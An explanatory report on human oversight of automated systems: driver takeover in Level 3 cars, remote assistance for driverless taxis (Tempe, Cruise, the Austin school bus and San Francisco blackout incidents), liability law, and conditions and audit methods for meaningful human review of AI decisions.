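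In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving on Public Roads* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022), thirty people travelled in a car that seemed to drive itself but had a hidden person controlling it. Each received four requests to take over. They often looked first at the instrument display, away from the road. Their attention to the road ahead took more than 15 seconds to return to the level of ordinary driving.

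The ten-second window is long enough for most drivers to take the wheel, but some will have control before they understand the traffic. A rule that only checks for hands on the wheel and a glance at the road can miss this. These drivers need the most help just after taking over, so the proposal to reduce the car's control gradually seems more useful than a few extra seconds of warning.

### Tempe: when the system never asked in time

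All of these experiments start with a request to take over. In the Uber crash in Tempe, that request left the operator practically no time to act. The test car needed constant supervision, so its operator was closer to a Level 2 driver than to a fallback user. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains how both the software and the supervision failed.

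Elaine Herzberg was walking her bicycle across a dark road, away from any crosswalk. The software could classify an object as a pedestrian only if it was near a crosswalk, so it kept switching her label between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. As a result, it repeatedly failed to predict that she would walk in front of the car, even though it had several seconds of data showing someone crossing the road.

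| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The radar detects her, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The classification keeps changing |
| 1.5 s | The software plans to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane |
| 1.2 s | It classifies her as a bicycle fully in the lane and can no longer steer around her; the one-second suppression of braking begins |
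| 0.2 s | The suppression ends, the car begins to slow and the alert sounds |
| 0.02 s | The operator turns the steering wheel |
| 0.7 s after impact | She brakes |

In the NTSB's timeline, the alert came at the end of the one-second delay. After the delay, the software braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it slowed the car gently and alerted the operator, so the design left the most difficult emergencies to her and warned her about them only after the delay.

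Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking so that it would not interfere with the test system. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with the braking on. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

The operator, who had a show playing on her phone, looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

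Uber had a camera facing the operator, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Some months before the crash, the company had also reduced the crew from two people to one. A supervisor who watched a few recordings each week might have noticed operators looking at their phones and intervened days before the crash.

Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber with a crime. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

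### Who answers for a missed handover

The operator in Tempe was supposed to be watching the road, but a Level 3 driver is allowed to look away. The law therefore has to specify when the driver becomes responsible again.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the driver of an authorised car becomes a "user-in-charge" while the car is driving itself, and generally cannot commit an offence through the way it drives. The company behind the system, the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to the regulator instead. When the car issues a transition demand, which tells the driver to take over, the immunity lasts until the time allowed for taking over runs out. The driver is then legally responsible again, even if they have not touched the wheel.

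For a few seconds, then, the law may treat her as the driver of a car that is slowing itself to a stop. Any offence, such as careless driving, would still have to be proved against her. The Act also requires an authorised car to deal safely with a user who fails to respond, so the company cannot rely on her legal duty in place of a safe stop. The government plans to fully implement the Act in the second half of 2027.

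The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to compensate the victims of an accident that an automated car causes while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured pedestrian does not first have to prove whether the user or the software was to blame.

Under section 1a of Germany's Road Traffic Act, a person who switches on an automated driving system and uses it is still the driver, even while the car steers itself. Section 1b allows drivers to turn their attention away from traffic, but they must remain alert enough to take over without delay when the system prompts them to or when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer drive properly. If smoke is coming from the bonnet, for example, the driver cannot use the lack of a prompt as a defence.

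The German act does not define "without delay" in seconds. The system must leave the driver enough time to take over, and a court would have to decide whether 12 seconds was too slow in a given case. The driver is liable for damage unless she shows she was not at fault, while the car's keeper is generally liable regardless of fault. The car must record when control switches between the driver and the system and when the system asks for a handover, which gives the court better evidence than the driver's memory.

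The British rule is easier to apply because the transition period has a definite end. The German rule deals better with dangers that are obvious to any person but that the software misses, although it makes the driver's freedom to look away less certain, because she cannot know what she should have noticed while watching a film. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving. The British rule follows that principle until the transition period ends, while the German rule departs from it when the warning signs are obvious.

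### Can a distracted person be a safeguard?

Critics of Level 3 say that it gives people the task they do worst, which is staying ready to take over. The better the system, the less often the driver has to act, and the less prepared she is when she must. Slides published in 2021 by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, include a warning that a reliable system may leave the driver unavailable when she is needed. The long takeover times and the 15 seconds of poor attention support this.

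Defenders can reply that the design does not depend on the driver taking over. The car monitors whether she is available, gives her time to respond when it demands that she take over, and makes a safe stop if she doesn't. On this view, her intervention mainly lets the journey continue. If she doesn't respond within ten seconds, the car stops and she arrives late.

The reply is convincing for limits that the system recognises, such as the end of a motorway or a sensor failure it detects. In those cases, even a sleeping driver need not lead to a crash. The reply is less convincing about the stop itself. A car standing in a motorway lane with its hazard lights on is safer than one that keeps driving when it can't sense the road, but the driver behind may not expect it. Reaching the hard shoulder would reduce that risk, but the system would have to be able to change lanes while something is wrong.

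Handing control back fails when the system does not detect the danger in time. If the Tempe software had been in a Level 3 car, an excellent camera watching the driver and a well-designed safe stop would have made little difference, because the software detected the danger too late to use either. A Level 2 driver has a duty to watch for such mistakes, even if people perform that duty badly. A Level 3 driver is allowed to look away, so if the software misses a pedestrian, probably nobody in the car will notice.

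A distracted person can therefore be an adequate fallback when the motorway ends, but not when the system misses a hazard. Manufacturers and approval authorities have to intervene against missed hazards before the car goes on sale, by testing what the software fails to recognise and restricting where it may drive. Someone judging a Level 3 system should ask for evidence on missed hazards before asking about the slowest takeover times and how often the car had to stop itself.

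## Driverless cars: remote staff, safe stops and investigations afterwards

A driverless car has nobody in the front seat to notice what the software misses. People elsewhere can help only if the car contacts them in time or they happen to be watching. UN Regulation No. 185 does not require such cars to have a fallback user. But Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for over 25 years, writes in the essay *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that every company serious about running driverless taxis or lorries has remote staff.

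### What remote staff do

Remote workers can intervene in four ways, and the result of doing nothing differs between them.

| What the person does | Example | What usually happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a question | Says whether a traffic light is working | The car waits, or the software works out the answer |
| Approves a manoeuvre | Lets the car use the opposite lane to pass an obstruction | The car stays where it is |
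| Orders a stop | Takes cars off the road during a flood | The cars keep driving |
| Drives | Moves a stranded car out of a traffic lane | The car stays where it is |

The first two are remote assistance. In the last, a person drives from a distance, perhaps with a steering wheel and pedals.

Waymo says its staff advise its cars but do not drive them. In a letter to a US senator, described in Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the company said these workers do not watch the cars for signs of trouble. The software contacts them when a situation is ambiguous, and advice arrives within seconds on average. Most of the time the software resolves the question without help, and it does not have to follow the advice it gets. One US team can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph (3 km/h), but Waymo says it has done so only in training.

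Because nobody is watching the car, human intervention depends on the software detecting when it is uncertain. If the software is wrong but its confidence is high, it sends no request for help. Level 3 cars have the same weakness, although a Level 3 driver might look up and notice the problem.

Koopman argues that what matters is whether a remote worker's decision can hurt someone, even if the worker only gives advice and does not steer the car. Remote workers may have to decide whether a shape on the road is a person, or whether a car can safely move after a crash. In January 2024, a Waymo car went through a red light after a remote worker gave it a wrong command. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, though nobody reported an injury.

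The car's collision avoidance still protects people whatever the remote worker says, but not from every danger. The moped rider fell without any collision, and a car can also break a traffic rule meant to protect people its sensors haven't detected yet, such as a child about to step out from behind a bus.

### Austin: enough time, wrong answer

The Austin school bus was picking up children on East Oltorf Street at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the NTSB, the Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it.

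The Waymo's software sent a question about the school bus's signals to remote assistance. Another car passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them driven by people, and nobody was hurt.

The timing of the question was ideal because the car stayed stopped until it received an answer. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that the passing cars prompted the question, although the NTSB gives only the order of events. If the passing cars did prompt it, the software's uncertainty came partly from other drivers breaking the law.

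Nobody has yet explained the agent's answer. The agent might have had a poor view, misread the question or hurried. A slow connection is a less likely cause, because Waymo puts the average delay to its US staff at 150 milliseconds and the bus had its arms out throughout. The car's ability to reject advice didn't help. Software can reject an answer only if it has evidence against it, and the car had presumably requested help because its own evidence was unclear.

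A designer can reduce this risk by considering the consequences of each possible mistake. The car waits at an empty bus for a minute if the agent wrongly answers "yes", but may hit a child if the agent wrongly answers "no". The car could therefore stay put unless two people independently say that the signals are off. If each wrongly said so in 2% of cases, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.04%. In practice the improvement would be smaller, since both would be looking at the same pictures, and the second check would require more staff.

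The NTSB's findings are still preliminary, and its investigation could take 12 to 14 months from January 2026 (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). The agency has since added another Austin incident, from 25 March (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, 2026).

### San Francisco, 2023: a car that did not wait

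In the 2023 Cruise crash, remote staff had no chance to respond. The driverless taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. Its software misjudged the type of crash, and the car began to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

The car had sent a crash alert to Cruise's remote centre but, as Koopman explains, did not wait for a reply before moving. An alert like this informs people without letting them intervene. In terms of the timing formula, the second harm began before anyone could have even noticed the message.

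| | Austin, 2026 | Cruise, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the software recognise the problem? | It recognised that it was unsure | It misjudged the crash |
| Did the car contact a person? | Yes | Yes |
| Did it wait for an answer? | Yes | No |
| What went wrong with the intervention? | The answer was wrong | It could not happen in time |

Cruise could have given its staff time by keeping the car still after any crash that might involve a pedestrian until a person released it. By contrast, the Waymo in Santa Monica stopped in its lane almost immediately and moved only when the remote agent directed it, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

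Waiting would not have been enough by itself. Koopman imagines the Cruise car pausing and a remote operator telling it to pull over anyway, without noticing the person underneath. The operator would need pictures and sound good enough to confirm that nobody is under the car, and instructions to leave it where it is if they can't confirm that. A stationary car may block a lane, but after a collision with a pedestrian, that is usually less dangerous than moving the car.

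### The rules on remote supervision

German law allows a driverless car to operate only in an approved area and with a named person in charge, the "technical supervisor", who must be able to deactivate the car at any time and to enable driving manoeuvres. Simmons & Simmons' *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that the supervisor needs a driving licence and either a university degree or a state-certified technician's qualification in engineering.

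The supervisor therefore has both roles in Baum and Laux's scheme, acting as a gate when enabling a manoeuvre and as a switch when deactivating the car. The switch is useful only if the supervisor knows that something is wrong, and being able to use it "at any time" does not guarantee that anyone is watching. An engineering qualification may help a supervisor understand a fault, but it would not have made the Austin bus's lights easier to see.

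Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles. It provides for a "remote intervention operator", a person outside the vehicle who can assist but may not drive it, as the automated system must keep performing the driving task. Member states still have their own laws on where approved vehicles may run. France's law allocates responsibility among those involved, including people authorised to intervene remotely. Sweden's rules for trials require a responsible person who can always monitor the car and step in, from inside or remotely.

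California's permit rules require a communication link that lets a remote operator follow the car's status and talk to its passengers. The link allows human intervention but doesn't ensure that a competent person answers quickly. At the end of 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was working on stricter standards for remote drivers, according to *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail.

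The UK chose to regulate the business that runs the service. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a licensed operator will be responsible for detecting and dealing with problems on journeys that have no user-in-charge. Licensing has not started because the government has not yet fully implemented the Act. The advantage of licensing is that operators must have enough staff as well as qualified staff, which matters when many cars need help at once.

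### What seven companies told a senator

The most detailed public figures on remote staff in the United States come from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey of Massachusetts. In February 2026 he sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published the answers in March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), which found that no federal standards govern the work of remote staff.

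None of the seven companies disclosed how often its staff intervene. Only Waymo uses staff overseas. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars, and that about half of its agents work in the Philippines. Those in the Philippines need a local driving licence but not an American one, which Markey's office regards as a safety risk because road rules differ. The concern is reasonable for questions about school buses, but the agent in the Austin case was in Michigan, not overseas.

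The companies also reported how long a signal takes to travel between a car and its remote staff:

| Company | Average one-way delay, milliseconds | Worst case, milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 | – |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to it | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

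(A dash means that the inquiry's report gives no figure.)

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats these differences as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. But it concedes that nobody has established what delay would be dangerous for remote assistance. When a stationary car is waiting for advice, an extra tenth of a second matters far less than the several seconds a person needs to look and decide.

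The delay matters most when staff drive the car remotely, which Tesla's staff are allowed to do at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). At that speed, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Tesla gave no figures for its delay.

All seven companies said their software would ignore dangerous advice. The inquiry rightly cites the Austin bus case as evidence against this. The case shows that a company cannot rely on the car to catch every mistake, although a single case cannot show how often the protection fails.

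### How many people a fleet needs

A remote worker can have the right training, a fast connection and full authority, and still be busy with another car. A simple formula gives the average workload:

*agents busy = number of cars × length of a question ÷ time between questions from one car*

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each car sends one question every two hours, and an agent needs 30 seconds to deal with it. Answering these questions would keep about 4 agents busy on average (1,000 × 30 ÷ 7,200). If each car sent a question every five minutes instead, the average would be 100 agents (1,000 × 30 ÷ 300).

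These are averages, and questions arrive unevenly, so a company needs spare staff. Under the standard queueing formula for call centres, which assumes that calls arrive independently and vary in length, five agents would leave 62% of the cars in the quiet fleet waiting, and the average wait would be about 22 seconds. With eight agents, only about 7% would wait, and the average would be roughly half a second. The same three extra agents would hardly help once the workload reached 100.

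A rough calculation from Waymo's published figures suggests that if all 3,000 cars were driving, 70 agents could handle one 30-second request from each car about every 21 minutes before falling behind. Waymo hasn't disclosed how often its cars request help, which is the most important missing number for judging whether a remote team is large enough. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell how close the team usually comes to that limit.

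### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation left about a third of San Francisco without power, and traffic lights went out. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a junction with unlit signals as a four-way stop. Sometimes, however, the software sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and the car waits for the answer. This precaution is sensible at one junction, but hundreds of cars faced the same problem during the power cut.

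Waymo (2026) reported to California's Public Utilities Commission that its systems detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon that day, and that its cars had few difficulties for several hours. At around 5 pm, by its account, requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes from which they could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest staff had to collect it. The total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals.

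The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If half of those crossings fell in the 55 minutes before the suspension, and every one required a 30-second answer, then by the capacity formula only about 32 agents would have been busy, fewer than half of the 70 on duty. With two-minute answers, the number would have been about 127. The real requests may have taken longer than 30 seconds, come in a sharper burst or competed with calls from other cities. The filing gives neither their number nor their length, so it's impossible to say which.

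The network may have failed too. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the remote team was overwhelmed and that the cars lost contact when mobile service went down. Extra agents would have helped with a queue, but not with cars they couldn't reach.

A safe stop, the normal response to uncertainty, endangered people elsewhere. At 5:46 pm the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to messages reported in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that the city's emergency department had trouble reaching the company and that one department worker spent almost an hour on hold. The head of the department testified that police had helped move cars at at least four intersections. Waymo knew of two cars that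 emergency workers had moved by hand.

Whether a stop is safe depends on where the car stops and how long it stays there. A car waiting at the kerb does little harm, but one stopped in a junction can delay an ambulance. The operator has to decide in advance where cars may wait and for how long before someone collects them.

The experts disagreed about the remedy. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former NHTSA adviser, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for major failures. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection and that less human interference would make them safer. Both may be right, since backup staff help when requests for assistance queue up, and cars that can clear a junction alone help when the network is down.

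Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests its cars send to staff. Staff can now mark a whole area as blacked out, which gives the cars more information. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals also triggers an internal alert. The alert could matter more than hiring more staff, because a manager who suspends service early intervenes in every car at once. On the day of the blackout, Waymo suspended service nearly an hour after requests surged and about six hours after the first signals went dark.

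### Reports and penalties after the event

When remote staff and safe stops fail, authorities can investigate and try to prevent a recurrence, but only if they learn what happened. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, but this requirement doesn't apply when a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, explains that in Austin, cameras on the buses recorded these violations and the school district reported them to the police.

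California collects data on one kind of failure that involves no crash, the two-minute stops that Waymo counted after the power cut. Its Public Utilities Commission introduced this measure in 2024. Waymo normally claims confidentiality for such data but released that day's figures voluntarily. It also points out that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that the car needed the help it got. Regulators could still use the measure to spot a bad day, but not to judge how well an agent handled a particular car.

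The authorities that receive such information have unequal powers. The NTSB finds causes and makes recommendations that it cannot enforce, although companies typically adopt them, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). A permit authority can take cars off the road. After the Cruise crash, regulators revoked the company's permit, and Cruise eventually ceased operations. That protected other pedestrians from the same software but also closed a whole service.

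### A recall, and the incidents that followed

A recall of driverless taxis may record a software change that the company has already made, without any cars returning to a garage. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the school bus problem to a software release that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The software could wrongly classify a car that had stopped for a bus as being in the bus's way. The car then moved off to make room, while children might still be crossing.

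| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo installs the release widely |
| 22 September | First known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides on an urgent fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in all affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall for 3,067 vehicles |

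Every car had had the fix for more than three weeks by the time of the filing, so the recall changed nothing in the cars, but it put the defect and its cause on the public record. The 56 days between the first known case and the last installation were the period that mattered for the children's safety. All 12 police citations that Waymo links to the defect date from those weeks.

The violations continued. Blad reports 23 in Austin by late January 2026, some of them after the update, and nine in Atlanta since May 2025. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix had been adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

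The fix corrected the software's predictions, which addressed one reason a car might set off too early. It would not prevent what happened on 12 January, when the car drove on after a remote agent gave a wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the causes of the incidents, but a company investigating a repeated failure should check its remote agents' answers as well as its code.

In its defense, Waymo told CBS News that its cars perform better around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 school bus violations a year in Austin. The five human drivers on East Oltorf Street are some evidence for this. But a fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, because there are far more human drivers than Waymos. Waymo also says it has received no citations since March 2026, which is encouraging, though schools were closed for part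 of that time.

While Waymo looked for a complete solution, it could have stopped operating around schools when children were arriving and leaving, as Austin's school district had asked. In an email of 24 November 2025, Topka asked on NHTSA's behalf whether Waymo had done so or planned to (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Shepardson reports that the company refused the district's request.

Waymo handled a later defect differently. In 2026 it recalled software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. According to a recall letter from NHTSA (2026), Waymo had already tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps while the final remedy was still under development. All affected cars had these interim restrictions by 20 April. With a similar limit around school buses, Waymo would have lost some rides each morning and afternoon,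 but the limit would have protected children while engineers investigated why the cars moved, without relying on a remote agent to read the bus's lights correctly.

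## Checking whether the person can change the outcome

Waymo's remote agent in Austin had enough time to answer the question about the school bus but got it wrong. Early intervention prevents harm only if the person can recognise and correct a mistake, and a company's written procedures rarely show whether staff can do that.

Suppose a lender's software refuses 1,000 loan applications a week, and an employee must confirm each refusal before the lender sends it. On paper, the employee can block any refusal, but an auditor needs to find out whether employees can turn a wrong refusal into an approval, and how often they do.

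### Four conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. In their account, a person can do this reliably only if they have causal power (some available action would avert the harm), epistemic access (they know the action is needed), self-control (they are able to carry it out) and fitting intentions (they want to). How much of each they need depends on the setting. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone checking a university admissions tool may only need to be able to disregard its recommendation.

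The EDPS uses the same conditions but replaces self-control with authority, meaning that operators must be able to override the system when appropriate. Authority matters in an office, where a manager may discourage overrides. But self-control also covers attention and fatigue. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, which could be so dull that anyone's mind would wander. That person might have full authority and still miss a danger, so an auditor should check both authority and self-control.

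| Condition | Evidence to ask for | Usual failure | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means to intervene | A demonstration in which a reviewer changes a test case and the auditor follows it through to the customer's letter | The reviewer can comment or delay but cannot change the result | The log contains corrections that never reached a customer |
| Relevant information | The reviewer's actual screen, and the time available for each case | The screen shows a score without the facts behind it | Reviewers change a decision only when the customer sends new evidence |
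| Authority and self-control | Written power to override, caseloads, shift lengths, and what happened to staff who used the power | Overrides need a manager's consent, or the work is too fast or too dull | Overrides come from a few people, or stop towards the end of a shift |
| Fitting intentions | Targets, bonuses and appraisal forms | The company rewards speed or refusals | Staff correct mistakes that cost the company money more often than mistakes that cost customers money |

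**Means to intervene.** Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a broken stop button or an objection that an organisation ignores by default. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

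**Relevant information.** If the lender's software misreads a monthly income of €3,200 as €320, a reviewer who sees only a low credit score cannot find the mistake. An auditor can test for this by taking a known error and checking whether anything on the reviewer's screen would reveal it. Reviewers also need to understand what they see. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers reportedly had too little training to interpret a tool that scores the risk of severe domestic violence, and sometimes followed it uncritically.

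**Authority and self-control.** One full-time reviewer working 37.5 hours could spend at most two and a quarter minutes on each of the lender's 1,000 refusals. If reading a file takes six minutes, the reviewer can read only 375 of them and has little real authority over the rest. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people may also leave a wrong output alone if they must file a report after overriding it and doubt they could justify the override. A lender could reduce this pressure by asking for a one-line reason whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees with the output.

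**Fitting intentions.** A manager may have to make hiring fair while also inviting only the candidates who look best on paper. Sterz and colleagues expect the manager's oversight to suffer when these goals conflict. Volume targets had a similar effect on oversight under Robodebt. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops, says that designers cannot prevent bad intentions but can make good ones more likely by giving overseers varied, satisfying work. An auditor should start with the overseers' targets because they are easier to audit than motives.

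### What the UK regulator expects

In its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, the ICO lists what a person should do or have for their involvement in a decision to count as meaningful:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
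- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The list covers means, information and authority but not intentions, so a reviewer whose bonus depends on refusing loans could arguably satisfy every item.

The draft requires the person to be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while a change is still possible. Designing the system or only entering the data does not count. Occasional spot checks are not enough because nobody is involved in the cases they miss. The lender that confirms every refusal before sending it passes this part of the test, but a lender that only samples the previous week's refusals does not.

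The ICO gives the example of a manager who warns an employee about lateness after reviewing records from an automated clocking-in system. This case is easy because the manager can understand a list of arrival times. A loan officer may struggle to question a score that combines many pieces of personal data, and the draft gives this difficulty as the reason for looking closely at profiling.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) uses "human intervention" to mean review on request and "human involvement" for the earlier stage. The reviewer needs authority and training similar to those of the person involved earlier, as well as access to the original facts and any new evidence from the customer. The organisation should record how the person reviewed the decision. The usual one-month limit for answering requests applies, so a competent review can still come too late.

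The guidance appears to be unfinished. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to the ICO (2026), and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that a final version was due in the summer. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The final guidance will inform a statutory code that Mondaq does not expect to take effect until 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases. (The regulator itself changed on 30 September, when a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions, as the DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) explains.)

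Organisations tend to describe their own checks favourably. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, cites government research in which about 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% said they had no oversight. But when the ICO examined recruitment at more than 30 employers, it found that they often relied on automated tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Both findings can be true because they cover different groups of organisations. Still, an auditor should not accept a company's word that its staff check the software's work.

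EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* concerns drivers' accounts that Uber's software deactivated without human involvement. This recent fine gives little help with borderline cases because it does not show how much review would have been enough. Uber has appealed.

### What experiments have found

A qualified person with the evidence in front of them can still follow a wrong suggestion. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists each assessed mammograms from a set of 50. Software suggested a category for each image on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast scans. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. The EDPS does not say by how much, so its summary does not show whether more experienced radiologists were less affected.

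Radiologists have the training, and the image contains at least some of the information they need. The study therefore suggests that formally meeting the conditions is not enough if the software's answer shapes how people look at the evidence. Sterz and colleagues call this anchoring. Someone who sees a high risk score first will notice the facts that fit it.

In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), summarised by the EDPS, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) examined whether people correct unfair recommendations. They ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, along with interviews and workshops. Some participants saw recommendations from an AI system and others decided without them. The researchers used two systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias.

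Participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. This differs from automation bias. A loan officer might think hard about each recommendation and still approve an unfair refusal because it seems good for the bank. Training that officer to distrust software would not help much, but changing the bank's instructions might.

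The comparison group is worth copying because it shows how the software's answers affect reviewers' judgement. An auditor could give one group of reviewers the answers and another group the same files without them. If reviewers find 60% of errors on their own but 30% when they see the software's recommendation first, the lender could have them record their own view before revealing the recommendation.

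That order of work takes longer, and people may dislike it. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case for a while before they decide partly counters anchoring but makes them less willing to accept the system. Training that shows staff examples of the system's failures can also reduce automation bias. Neither method would help a driver who has two seconds to respond.

Reviewers can also trust software too little and override correct answers, so a lender that simply tells its staff to disagree more often may replace one kind of mistake with another.

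### Why an explanation can make a reviewer less careful

Giving reviewers an explanation may not be enough to meet the information condition. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. Some saw recommendations from a machine-learning system, with various kinds of explanation. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose the right treatment significantly less often.

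An explanation usually shows the reviewer why the software produced an answer, and even a wrong answer can have a clear explanation. For example, software that has misread an applicant's payslip might refuse a loan with the explanation "Income too low for the repayments". The explanation accurately describes how the software reached its decision, even though the applicant's income is high enough. Because it sounds like a good reason to refuse a loan, a busy reviewer may not look any further.

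However, according to the EDPS, results from Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) suggest that good explanations can reduce automation bias by making people engage more critically. The study found that people valued explanations most when the task was difficult, the explanation was simple and they had an incentive such as money.

Simple explanations therefore appear to have helped in one setting and done harm in another. This may be because some explanations help reviewers check an answer, while others only make them more likely to believe it. For example, an explanation that read "Monthly income €320, payslip, page 2" and linked to the page would let the loan officer find the mistake in seconds. The EDPS also warns that explanations may not reveal when a case is too unusual for the system to handle. An auditor should test each type of explanation on cases where the software is wrong, because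 reviewers' opinions of an explanation do not show whether it helps them catch mistakes.

### What an override rate shows

Companies can easily count how often staff change the software's answer. This override rate depends on how often the software is wrong as well as on how well people review it:

*override rate = error rate × share of errors caught + (1 − error rate) × share of correct answers overturned*

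Three very different teams could each override 3% of 1,000 answers:

| Team | Software errors | Errors caught | Correct answers overturned | Wrong outcomes after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches everything | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Misses most errors | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Overrides at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 58 |

A low override rate alone therefore doesn't show how well a team performs. The best and worst teams look the same in the company's statistics, even though the random team almost doubles the number of wrong outcomes.

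An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Officers could have corrected every mistake if the system was wrong in 5% of cases, but at most a quarter of them if it was wrong in 20%. The EDPS rightly treats the figure as a reason to ask whether officers exercised independent judgement, rather than as proof that they did not.

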